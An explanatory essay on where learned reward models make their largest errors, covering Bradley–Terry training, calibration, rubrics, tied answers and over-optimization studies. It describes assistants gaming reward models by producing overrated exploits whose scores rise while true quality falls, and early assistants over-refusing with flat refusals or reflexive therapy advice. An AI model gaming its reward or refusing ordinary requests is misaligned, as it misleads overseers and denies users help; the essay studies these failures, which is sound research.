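# Where in the score range learned reward models make their largest errors

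## Reward models, their scores and how their errors are measured

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number scoring how good the response is. Developers fit it to human or AI judgements, then use it in place of the judges because people cannot read every output from a training run. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that shaped ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF into three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect preference data and fit a reward model to it, then adjust the language model so that its responses score well. When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can base the reward on that check instead of a learned score. They still need a model of somebody's judgement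 for qualities that a program cannot check, such as whether an explanation is clear.

The reward model is an imperfect proxy. Where in the score range its errors occur matters as well as how many there are, because a developer who keeps only the highest-scoring response needs accurate scores at the top of the range, while one who worries about the worst outputs needs them at the bottom.

### Training on comparisons

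Preference data mostly consists of choices. A rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers chat with an AI assistant and choose between two replies at every turn. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, turns such choices into scores. It gives each response a hidden strength $p > 0$ and supposes that a judge picks A over B with probability $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. If the score $s$ is the logarithm of the strength, this becomes

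$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(s_B - s_A)}$$

When two responses have equal scores, judges are equally likely to prefer either one. A response that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred, and this rises to 88% for a two-point difference and 95% for three.

To train the network, developers usually take a language model, add a small layer that outputs one number, and minimise $-\log P(\text{chosen preferred to rejected})$ over the collected pairs. The loss for a pair is 3.05 when the rejected response scores three points higher, 0.69 when the two tie, and 0.05 when the chosen response scores three points higher. Widening that last gap to five points lowers the loss by only another 0.04. Training therefore strongly corrects pairs ranked in the wrong order but hardly changes the scores of pairs that are already well separated, so the exact size of a large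 gap gets little correction.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that a developer can add any constant to all the scores for one prompt, and a different constant for the next prompt, without changing how well the reward model fits the data. A poem that scores 6 is therefore not necessarily better than an answer about tax that scores 4. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to combine several reward models, which makes no sense if each has its own arbitrary offsets, so they added a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero. Reward models trained on ratings of single responses, such as toxicity labels, don't have these arbitrary offsets and don't need the penalty.

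*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, recommends evaluating a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it produces downstream, rather than reading the raw score as an absolute measure of worth. "The top of the score range" therefore has a clear meaning among responses to one prompt, but across prompts it depends on a convention for aligning the scores.

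The formula also assumes that a judge perceives the true gap in quality plus random noise that follows a logistic distribution, as *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows by deriving it from a more general model. Real preferences may not fit this assumption. For example, people can favour A over B, B over C, and C over A, and no set of scores reproduces those choices. When preferences do not fit, *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that the best-fitting scores depend on which responses were compared. Two teams could therefore question the same raters about different responses and end up with reward models that err in different places.

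### Order, size and confidence

A reward model errs when its score departs from *true quality*, which is how good the response is by the standard the model is meant to capture. Nobody observes true quality directly, so experimenters use a stand-in, such as an answer key, human votes or a stronger judge, and these stand-ins have errors too. In Bai and colleagues' data, the researchers and their crowdworkers agreed on about 63% of choices. Eisenstein and colleagues judged their results with a larger reward model. They worried that it might make similar mistakes to the smaller ones because it was trained on the same data, so they also used a separate language model as a judge.

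Benchmarks usually count how often a reward model puts two responses in the **wrong order**. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines pairwise accuracy as the share of response pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as their true quality. Random guessing would get 50%. Eisenstein and colleagues' small and medium reward models reached 66% to 71% on summaries of Reddit posts, and their largest reached 79.5%. The benchmark *RMGAP* (2026) adds a stricter measure, best-of-N accuracy, which counts the reward model as correct only if it scores the preferred response above every alternative.

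The stricter count is useful because pairwise accuracy is a poor guide to which candidate a reward model scores highest. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models per task at each of three sizes, varying only the random seeds. On summaries and assistant dialogue, the standard deviation of accuracy among models of the same size was less than one percentage point. Yet two models that started from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different candidates, out of 16, more than half the time.

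**Wrong size** is the distance between the assigned score and the true quality, once both are on a common scale. Pairwise accuracy does not measure it. If three responses have true qualities of 1, 5 and 9, a reward model that scores them 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 orders every pair correctly but overrates the worst by 3.9 points and underrates the best by as much. Razin and colleagues prove that training with a reward model that has perfect pairwise accuracy can raise true quality arbitrarily slowly if the model barely separates the responses that the language model is likely to produce, and that a far less accurate one with wider gaps can do better. They prove the second result for a simplified language model with a separate adjustable number for every output, but their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters support the same conclusion.

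**Wrong confidence** is a failure of calibration. The Bradley–Terry formula turns a score gap into a predicted probability that the higher-scoring response wins. In a calibrated reward model, these probabilities match the observed win rates, so among all pairs with a gap of one point, the higher-scoring response should win 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues plotted accuracy against score gap. Their reward models trained only on helpfulness data followed the ideal curve closely, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident.

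The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by stated probability, takes the difference between stated probability and observed frequency in each bin, and averages the differences, weighting each bin by its number of cases. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on real user conversations, reports an error below 3%. Accuracy also rose to 87% on the half of the pairs with the widest score gaps. Before measuring the error, however, the researchers fitted a two-parameter rescaling on half of the data, which removed any uniform exaggeration of the gaps.

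A reward model can easily make one of these errors without the others. If it picks the better response 65% of the time and gives every pick a probability of 65%, it is perfectly calibrated but ranks 35% of pairs in the wrong order. A calibrated model can also get the sizes of score gaps wrong. Suppose a reward model scores the better response one point higher in each of two pairs, which predicts that it wins 73% of the time, but the true gaps, in the same units, are 3 and 0.04. The better responses then win 95% and 51% of the time. These rates average to 73%, so the calibration plot looks ideal even though both gaps are wrong.

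In real reward models, calibration and accuracy are related but not interchangeable. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) studied reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which each model scores four candidate responses. They converted the scores into a probability that each candidate is the best. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. The link was strongest for safety and staying on the question, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a small error in mathematics or instruction following can ruin an answer, which makes confidence a poor guide to correctness.

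All of these figures are averages over a test set, so they don't show where the errors are. If a bin holds 2% of the pairs and the stated probability there is off by 50 percentage points, it adds only one percentage point to the expected calibration error. Bai and colleagues' models were well calibrated, but on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness they made confident, wrong predictions on a few comparisons. In each of these, the better response admitted ignorance, and the worse one was fluent and looked thorough but was misleading. Bai and colleagues note that people had written the worst of these examples, whereas the training data contained only model-generated text.

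A test set can also become unrepresentative, because training changes the outputs that the reward model has to score. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) deals with this by measuring calibration on the language model's own answers during training. Each run had 25,600 answers, all checked against an answer key. The calibration error was 0.074 for the proposed reward and 0.141 for a more conventional one built on the same network, and the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout. The scores were therefore not inflated overall in this setting, but a few answers could still have been badly overrated.

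### Two uses of the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is to pick the highest score. In best-of-N, the developer draws N responses to a prompt and returns $\arg\max_i s(x, y_i)$, the one with the highest assigned score. The language model itself does not change. Reinforcement learning does change it, by making high-scoring responses more probable, and nearly always with a brake. The standard objective is

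$$\mathbb{E}\,[s(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the model it started from, and the KL divergence measures how far the first one's distribution over responses has moved from the second's. A larger $\beta$ keeps it closer to home. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use this penalty. Best-of-N has a built-in limit of the same sort: its divergence from the original model is at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$, about 1.8 for 16 samples and 3.2 for 64. Neither brake corrects the scores. Pushed far enough, both methods can run into over-optimization, where the assigned score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. In the synthetic tests of *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026), plain best-of-N was the optimal choice as long as the scores tracked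 the true reward, and it collapsed as soon as they became exploitable.

Lower-tail weighting looks at the other end. Its usual form is conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure that asks how bad things are on average within the worst given fraction of cases:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \mathbb{E}\,[R \mid R \le q_\alpha(R)]$$

Here $R$ is the score of a randomly drawn output and $q_\alpha$ is the level that a fraction $\alpha$ of outputs fall at or below. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and a thousand outputs, CVaR is the average of the lowest fifty scores. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, used CVaR to train language models to continue film reviews in a positive tone and online comments without toxicity. They object that good outputs can offset toxic ones in an ordinary average. Training started on whole batches and gradually narrowed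 to the prompts with the worst results. When the scores come from a reward model, a developer who cares about the CVaR of true quality can compute only the CVaR of the assigned score. If the reward model was trained on pairwise comparisons, its scores also include an arbitrary offset for each prompt. Because the tail pools outputs from many prompts, these offsets can determine which outputs fall in it. Chaudhary and colleagues avoided the offset problem by scoring single texts with sentiment and toxicity classifiers.

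### High by which measure?

"High-scoring outputs" can mean outputs that the reward model scores highly or outputs of high true quality. The model's errors make these two groups differ, so choosing one group rather than the other can reverse the conclusion about where the errors are largest.

The table below shows six invented responses to one prompt, "How do I get rid of a wasp nest in my attic?", in descending order of assigned score. Both numbers are on a scale from 0 to 10, so one can be subtracted from the other.

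| Response | Assigned score | True quality | Score minus quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit: a polished, confident guide built around a repellent that does not exist | 9.5 | 1 | +8.5 |
| Excellent answer: sound plan with one detail missing | 8 | 8.5 | −0.5 |
| Excellent answer: sound and complete plan | 7.5 | 9 | −1.5 |
| Missed harm: friendly instructions for burning the nest out with a lighter | 5 | 0 | +5 |
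| Mediocre answer: vague, with one usable tip | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| False alarm: a curt but workable answer that begins "Kill them at dusk" | 2 | 6 | −4 |

An *exploit* is an output of low true quality that the reward model gives a very high score. A *missed harm* is a harmful output that doesn't get a low score, and a *false alarm* is an acceptable output that gets a very low one.

The reward model orders 7 of the 15 possible pairs correctly, which is worse than chance but expected because the set was built from mistakes. Pairwise accuracy counts each wrong pair as one mistake, although some lose much more quality than others. Swapping the two excellent answers loses half a point of quality, and under the Bradley–Terry formula the reward model's scores give the wrong order a probability of only 62%. Ranking the exploit above the complete plan loses eight points, and the scores give that order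 a probability of 88%.

The reward model looks worse at the top of the range when the responses are sorted by assigned score, but much worse at the bottom when they are sorted by true quality. By assigned score, the top three are the exploit and the two excellent answers, with an average absolute error of 3.5 points, against 3.0 for the bottom three. By true quality, the top three are the two excellent answers and the false alarm, with an average of 2.0, and the bottom three are the mediocre answer, the exploit and the missed harm, with an average of 4.5. The exploit causes most of this difference because its error is 8.5 points and it has the highest assigned score in the table but the second-lowest true quality.

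The direction of the error also reverses with the sort order. The three responses with the highest assigned scores are overrated by 2.2 points on average, while the three with the highest true quality are underrated by 2.0. Some of this happens with any noisy measurement. A response is more likely to get a top score if its error is positive, so sorting by assigned score groups overrated responses at the top. Sorting by true quality doesn't have this effect, but on a scale with fixed ends, the worst responses can only be overrated. A report of "errors at the top" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether responses were sorted by assigned score or true quality.

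Three positions compete over where the largest errors lie:

- They lie at the top of the range, where strong responses are hard to tell apart and where exploits collect.
- They lie at the bottom, among harmful and poor outputs that the reward model scores as acceptable, and among acceptable ones that it scores as harmful.
- Height in the range is beside the point, and errors are largest wherever the quality gap between two responses is small or the training data is thin.

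## The case for the top of the range: telling strong responses apart

Bad responses tend to be easy to spot because they get a fact wrong, ignore half the request or stop in the middle of a sentence. Two strong responses may differ only in a missing caveat or a clearer order of steps, so a reward model that reliably rejects bad responses may still rank strong ones little better than chance. If so, its errors are most common at the top of the range.

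### Accuracy falls as responses get better

In 2022, Bai and colleagues ran an early check of whether reward models can tell strong responses apart. They took held-out comparisons and kept only the pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold. As they raised the threshold, their reward models ordered a smaller share of the remaining pairs correctly.

The check sorts responses by assigned score, so the pairs above a high threshold include overrated responses as well as excellent ones. Another result from the same project comes closer to sorting by true quality. Crowdworkers had compared responses from three sources:

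- a plain assistant, which the researchers had trained to behave as if it had just read sample conversations with a good assistant;
- the same kind of assistant with best-of-N on top, usually with N = 16;
- assistants trained by reinforcement learning, which the researchers replaced about once a week for five weeks.

The final reward model was trained on comparisons of responses from three sources. It ordered 74% of held-out pairs correctly when the responses came from the plain assistant, 70% when they came from best-of-N and 67% when they came from the reinforcement-learned assistants. Crowdworkers preferred best-of-N output to single samples, more so as N grew, and preferred the reinforcement-learned assistants to the plain one. The reward model also gave the later two sources higher scores, though using its scores alone to prove they were better would be circular.

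The fall in accuracy is real but modest. The error rate rises from 26% to 33%, or by about a quarter, and 67% accuracy is still well above chance. The reward model may not be responsible for all of the loss, because crowdworkers supplied the test's correct answers and may choose less consistently when both responses are strong. Bai and colleagues did remove some of the closest calls by discarding every comparison in which the crowdworker reported the weakest level of preference.

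They offered three possible causes for the threshold result, which the threshold check does not separate. Sophisticated responses may be harder to judge and require a more capable reward model. Very good responses are also rare, so the training data contains few of them. Finally, two high-scoring responses will have similar scores, and close pairs are harder to order anywhere in the range.

The dataset sizes are slight evidence that scarcity isn't the whole explanation. Accuracy was four points lower on the best-of-N responses than on the plain assistant's, even though best-of-N supplied more helpfulness comparisons (52,000 versus 44,000). The reinforcement-learned assistants supplied only 22,000, so scarcity could explain more of the further three-point drop on their responses.

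The scarcity of good replies clearly caused trouble with harmful requests. Crowdworkers who tried to provoke the assistant had to pick the *more harmful* of two replies, and the conversation continued from there. The resulting data contained many bad replies and almost no examples of handling a harmful request well. A reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good score. Early assistants trained this way recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure, and their harmlessness scores rose into the upper tail of those in the comparison data. Bai and colleagues wanted the assistant to act more like a hostage negotiator, explaining why the request was harmful and perhaps talking the user out of it, but their comparisons gave a reward model little basis for scoring such a reply above a flat refusal. They partly worked around the problem by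 training the assistant on a larger share of ordinary requests for help, but this did not fill the gap in the harmlessness data.

### Fresh comparisons from the newest model

As a more general remedy, they collected data where it was scarce. They trained the best assistant they could with the current reward model and had crowdworkers compare its responses, which should lie near the top of the score range. They then added these comparisons to the old ones, trained a new reward model on all of them, and repeated the process. Reinforcement learning tends to make an assistant's responses more alike, which would have made the new data less varied, so they gave crowdworkers several versions of the assistant at once.

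Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistants that came out of this process. But the newer assistants had also been trained with about 20% more comparisons and better settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled test. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons from the plain assistant and another on the same number drawn equally from the three sources. They then trained an assistant against each reward model with identical settings, using only the helpfulness data. Crowdworkers preferred the assistant from the mixed data.

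Replacing two-thirds of the comparisons with ones between stronger responses improved the assistants, even though the total number of comparisons stayed the same. But the test didn't measure whether the reward models became more accurate at the top of the range. The mixed data may instead have helped because its responses were more like those an assistant produces during reinforcement learning, whatever their quality. The fresh comparisons also didn't eliminate the gap, since the 67% figure comes from a reward model that had already trained on them.

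### Rubrics that tie two strong answers

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), accepted at ICLR 2026, later measured accuracy on strong and weak responses directly, using rubrics instead of a trained reward network. A rubric is a list of yes-or-no criteria for one prompt, each with a weight from 1 to 3. A language model checks the response against every criterion, and the score is the total weight of the criteria the response meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and also served as the reference judge that picked the better response in each pair. A smaller version of GPT-4.1 checked the criteria.

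Zhang and colleagues tested accuracy on 1,000 prompts. They drew high-reward pairs of responses from Qwen3-8B, a finished chat model, and low-reward pairs from Qwen3-8B-Base, the model before any training to follow instructions. The base model beat the chat model in only 4% to 11% of comparisons, depending on the prompts. Rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote from the prompt alone matched GPT-4.1's own choices on 66.2% of the low-reward pairs and 40.3% of the high-reward pairs.

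Rubrics give two responses the same score when they meet the same criteria, and Zhang and colleagues counted these ties as wrong, so a score of 40% isn't necessarily worse than guessing. The errors could be mostly misordered pairs or mostly ties. If a fifth of the strong pairs tied, the rubrics ordered the remaining pairs correctly about 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. If two-fifths tied, they ordered 67% of the rest correctly, and their main fault was failing to separate strong answers at all.

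One of the paper's medical examples shows how ties arise. The prompt describes a girl with chills, double vision and a swollen optic disc, and asks for the likely diagnosis. Both responses correctly name cavernous sinus thrombosis, a clot in a large vein behind the eyes, and call it an emergency. Each earns 18 of 20 points, losing two for omitting a medical disclaimer. But only one says the patient urgently needs a scan to confirm the diagnosis, and the rubric had no criterion for that.

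The judge had to choose a winner in every pair, even when two responses were equally good, so a rubric that correctly tied them was marked wrong. Pairs of strong responses may well include more of these equal pairs. GPT-4.1 may also be less consistent on close pairs, which would limit the score any rubric could reach. The 26-point difference is good evidence that rubrics agree with the judge much less often on strong answers, but it probably overstates how many of the disagreements are mistakes about quality.

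Zhang and colleagues then tried to make the rubrics better at telling the strongest responses apart. They scored a pool of candidate responses with the current rubric, took the two highest-scoring ones, asked GPT-4.1 what distinguished them and had it revise the rubric to reflect the difference. In the medical example, the revision added a criterion for urgent imaging and another for naming other nerves that the clot can affect. The two responses, which had tied, then scored 25 and 22 out of 27. Some rubrics went through one round of revision and others through four. The candidates were either "good" (from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite), "great" (from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro) or "great and diverse" (from 16 leading models).

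They also trained Qwen3-8B-Base by reinforcement learning against each set of rubrics and had GPT-4.1 compare each resulting model with Qwen3-8B. All figures below are percentages.

| Rubric | Agreement, strong pairs | Agreement, weak pairs | Win rate, general | Win rate, medical | Win rate, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 40.3 | 66.2 | 31.3 | 21.7 | 37.2 |
| One good pair | 42.2 | 67.9 | 33.5 | 22.4 | 39.1 |
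| One great pair | 45.8 | 66.7 | 36.8 | 26.5 | 42.2 |
| Four great pairs | 49.2 | 68.9 | 38.7 | 31.4 | 48.9 |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 47.9 | 69.8 | 39.7 | 34.4 | 49.6 |

Four rounds with great pairs raised agreement on strong responses by 8.9 points and on weak ones by only 2.7. The difference matters because better rubrics generally improve accuracy. *C2* (2026), a paper on training reward models to use rubrics, reports that high-quality rubrics raised the accuracy of two language-model judges by 8 and 14 points over using no rubric, on examples not sorted by response strength. Low-quality rubrics pushed both judges below 50%. If Zhang and colleagues had produced rubrics that were better in general, agreement on weak pairs should have risen about as much as agreement on strong ones.

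Models trained on the rubrics refined on great and diverse pairs also did better than models trained on the original rubrics. Their win rate was 8 points higher on general prompts and more than 12 points higher on medical and finance prompts. On general and medical prompts, training with the original rubrics worked less well than training the model to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers. In longer training runs, models trained on the original rubrics or on rubrics refined only once peaked early and then got worse because of over-optimization. Models trained on the great and diverse rubrics did not start to decline until much later. Zhang and colleagues also prove, in a simplified setting, that errors among the best responses do the most damage in training.

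Win rates and agreement on strong pairs don't always rise together. The great and diverse rubrics produced the best models in all three domains, although their agreement on strong pairs was 1.3 points lower than that of the rubrics from four great pairs. That difference is too small to mean much, because a figure based on 1,000 prompts, with one pair per prompt, has a margin of error of about three points either way.

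A bigger worry is that GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, judged the pairs and judged the finished models, so part of the gain could be a closer fit to its judgments. Zhang and colleagues chose this set-up to rule out disagreements between the rubric writer and the judge. They also tested the medical and finance models on benchmarks with criteria from human experts. The medical score rose from 0.300 to 0.351 and the finance score from 0.269 to 0.302, so a closer fit to GPT-4.1's judgments can't account for all of the improvement.

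Stronger responses gave mixed results when used to train ordinary reward models. On the medical prompts, Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models on pairs labelled by GPT-4.1. The assistant trained against the reward model won 26.8% of comparisons when the pairs came from the raw Qwen model and 22.4% when they came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Using both sets raised the win rate to 30.7% but did not change the expert-based medical score. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the Gemini pairs taught the reward model to favour surface features that the judge prefers. They used about 5,000 of the stronger responses and note that other teams have succeeded with up to 20 million. At the smaller scale, it seems to matter which model wrote the strong responses. Bai and colleagues took theirs from the assistant they were training rather than from a separate model such as Gemini.

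### Different scores for equally good answers

Ordinary reward models output a continuous number, so they almost never give two responses exactly the same score. Their characteristic fault is giving different scores to equally good answers. Most benchmarks can't detect this because every test item has a better and a worse response.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a partial exception. It contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. In five of its six domains (factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety and staying on the question), the reward model has to give its highest score to the one acceptable response out of four, so guessing gets 25%. To establish which response was acceptable, the researchers required two language models to agree on factual accuracy, used small programs to check whether responses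 followed precise instructions, and had people verify every item in mathematics and safety. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. These five domains still test whether a reward model can tell acceptable responses from unacceptable ones.

The sixth domain, Ties, has 102 handwritten questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model has to pass two tests on each question. The *accuracy* test requires every correct answer to score higher than every wrong one. The *margin* test compares two gaps:

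$$\min s(\text{correct}) - \max s(\text{wrong}) \;>\; \max s(\text{correct}) - \min s(\text{correct})$$

The margin test requires the lowest-scoring correct answer to outscore the highest-scoring wrong one by more than the spread among the correct answers. If the correct answers "red" and "violet" score 9 and 6, and the wrong answer "brown" scores 5, the reward model passes the accuracy test but fails the margin test, because violet is only one point above brown and three points below red.

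Malik and colleagues combine the two tests into one score, which runs from 67 to 91 for the leading models they list. This combined score hides a large difference between the tests. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran four popular reward models on Ties, reported the tests separately and added two measures of their own. *Discriminative ability* is how often a correct answer clearly outscores a wrong one. *Specificity* is how often two equally good answers get practically the same score, defined as differing by less than a tenth of the prompt's normalised score range.

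| Reward model | Accuracy test passed | Margin test passed | Discriminative ability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.0% | 52.0% | 99.2% | 42.4% |
| Skywork V2 | 88.2% | 46.1% | 98.1% | 45.2% |
| GRM | 83.3% | 44.1% | 97.0% | 41.4% |
| ArmoRM | 68.6% | 20.6% | 93.3% | 35.4% |

Skywork V1 scores every correct answer above every wrong one on 99% of the questions, but on nearly half of them the spread among its scores for correct answers is at least as wide as the gap between correct and wrong. This margin test is better evidence about the top of the range than the low specificity figures, because it measures spread only among correct answers. Viswanathan and colleagues treated all wrong answers to a question as equally bad and included pairs of them in the specificity measure, so some of the failures come from the bottom of the range. However, the margin test has no counterpart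 for wrong answers, so it can't show whether the top is worse than the bottom.

Score differences between strong responses can be arbitrary. For the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", Skywork V1 scored Hsieh Su-wei −8.2 and Barbora Strýcová −1.7, although they won the women's doubles together. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that 6.5-point gap means a 99.8% chance that a judge prefers Strýcová. The men's doubles champion Robert Farah scored −19.3, slightly below Jack Sock, who didn't win a title that year. Viswanathan and colleagues call this fault oversensitivity.

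They also prove that a reward model can have it while ranking perfectly. Suppose that quality comes in whole steps and that the score is the quality plus an arbitrary amount, always smaller than half a step in either direction. A better answer then always outscores a worse one, but two equally good answers still get different scores, sometimes almost a full step apart. The model ranks better answers above worse ones without error, but the sizes of the gaps between its scores are wrong, and so is its confidence about every pair of equally good answers.

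Training data contributes to this error. When two responses are equally good, a rater's choice between them reflects taste, mood or bias. Bai and colleagues left out ties, so their reward models were never trained on pairs labeled as equally good.

### What mistakes between good answers cost

For a single choice, these mistakes hardly matter, because preferring the slightly worse of two excellent answers loses little, and preferring one correct colour of the rainbow to another loses nothing. A reward model's errors can therefore be most frequent at the top of the range without being most harmful there.

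Malik and colleagues' training experiments give the reply some support. They took nine reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from about 50 to 69 and used each to train the same language model by reinforcement learning. Average results on nine tasks rose from 54.1 before training to between 59.5 and 60.7, and the reward model with the lowest benchmark score did slightly better than the one with the highest. Best-of-N results varied more across the same nine reward models, from 48.0 to 53.8, and the lowest came from the reward model with the lowest benchmark score. But the researchers deliberately used a fairly weak language model to write the 16 candidates, because stronger ones got so many right that the choice of reward model mattered less. However, most of these tasks are scored only on whether the answer is correct, so the results would not show the difference between a very good explanation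 and an excellent one.

That difference can be serious. Both answers to the medical question were good by most standards, but one left out the scan that a patient with a life-threatening clot needs.

The reply also leaves out what happens when training repeats a small preference thousands of times. Many developers use GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that draws a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four correct answers score 8.0, 8.1, 8.2 and 8.3, the method converts these scores to −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Four answers of very different quality that score 0, 1, 2 and 3 produce the same numbers. Once a language model answers a prompt correctly every time, it has only arbitrary score differences to learn from, and GRPO scales them up to the same size as large differences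 in quality. Random differences would cancel out over many prompts, but the effect of a consistent preference, such as for longer or more cautious wording, would accumulate.

Viswanathan and colleagues tested this by building such a preference into training data. In most pairs, one response followed the instructions and the other didn't. In the remaining 10% or 20%, both responses were equally correct or equally incorrect, and the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". They trained reward models on these mixtures and then trained a language model against each reward model.

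The language model got better at following instructions at first, then got worse with further training. With the 20% mixture, it also hedged heavily. Midway through training, when asked a riddle about a place that is easy to get into but hard to get out of, it answered, "I am a casino possibly a nightclub but likely a casino." The preference concerned only equally correct answers, but it made the model's answers less correct. With the 10% mixture, the decline was milder and the hedging less blatant.

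Their remedy is to make the scores coarser. The method runs the reward model several times on each response, with a few of its internal connections switched off at random, to see how much the score varies. It then groups responses whose scores are probably within a set distance of each other and gives every response in a group the same whole-number reward. In the hedging experiment, this kept performance on the main task from collapsing, and hedging increased only a little.

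The gains were less even with the four real reward models. Viswanathan and colleagues compared original and coarsened scores on three benchmarks and at two strengths of the KL penalty, for a total of 24 comparisons. Coarsening helped by more than one standard deviation in ten of them and never hurt by that much, but each result rests on only three training runs, and one standard deviation is a lenient threshold. Much of the benefit came from avoiding damage. With ArmoRM and the stronger penalty, training on the original scores cut the language model's result on a mathematics benchmark from 47.2 to 20.8, while training on the coarsened scores left it at 45.1. With Skywork V2, the average was lower with the coarsened scores (33.4) than with the original ones (51.6) because one of the three coarsened runs failed.

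Coarser scores also blur real differences. They raised GRM's specificity on Ties from 41.4% to 78.5% but lowered its discriminative ability from 97.0% to 82.6%. Zhang and colleagues improved training by adding distinctions between strong answers, while Viswanathan and colleagues improved it by removing them. Both results can hold if the added distinctions mostly tracked quality and the removed ones mostly didn't. A developer who wants to know in advance which kind of distinction a reward model is making needs comparisons in which judges can declare two strong responses equal, but Bai and colleagues discarded those comparisons.

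## The case for the top of the range: poor outputs that receive top scores

The other argument that the largest errors are at the top of the range rests on exploits, which are poor outputs that get very high scores. The error on an exploit can span most of the scale.

Exploits can matter even when a reward model rarely makes large errors. Suppose it badly overrates one response in a thousand and scores each of those above every sound answer. A batch of 32 responses then has about a 3% chance of containing at least one of these exploits, and a batch of 1,000 has about a 63% chance. Best-of-N returns an exploit whenever the batch contains one. Reinforcement learning can start producing exploits with fewer samples, because training on each high-scoring exploit makes similar responses more likely. This can happen even if the reward model scores good responses accurately.

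### Scores that rise while quality falls

Bai and colleagues encountered overrated outputs in two ways. First, their reward model made confident mistakes about honesty, though only three on a test where it chose correctly 86% of the time. In the worst of these, a user asks how US presidential elections work. One reply apologises for not knowing and suggests a Google search. The other gives a fluent account of the Electoral College but says there are 270 electors and a candidate needs 250 to win. (There are 538, and a candidate needs 270.) The reward model strongly preferred the fluent account. Its training data may have contributed to this. The researchers had told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check many facts, and crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work.

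Bai and colleagues tested whether training would lead an assistant to overrated outputs on its own. They split their comparisons into two halves and trained separate reward models on each. They then trained assistants of seven sizes against the first half's reward models and scored the results with the second half's. The two scores agreed closely at first, but the second half's score fell behind later in training. Both sets of reward models had learned from the same kind of data, so a real improvement should have raised both scores about equally. The gap probably reflects errors specific to the first half's models, which the assistants had learned to exploit.

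The gap between the two reward models' scores opened at high scores, and larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. The test probably understates the problem, because two reward models trained on similar data can share a flaw, which would produce no gap. Bai and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare assistants from different stages of training. The assistants did improve, but the crowdworkers' choices did not match the win rates the scores predicted.

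Quality can rise even when scores are inflated, so these results don't show that optimization makes outputs worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that it can. They needed far more quality judgements than people could supply, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on those labels, and then optimized language models against the smaller reward models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's scores rose at first and then fell.

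They measured the amount of optimization by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and found that two simple formulas fitted the reference score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the early gains and $\beta$ sets how quickly losses build up, with separate values for each method. For best-of-N, the reference score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the gain is back to zero. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000. This extrapolation is smaller than the increase in N suggests, because $d$ rises only from 2.4 to 3.2.

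Larger reward models had smaller values of $\beta$. More training comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The size of the language model mattered little, as the gap between assigned and reference scores was almost the same with 6 billion parameters as with 1.2 billion. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had much the same effect on the reference score as stopping early.

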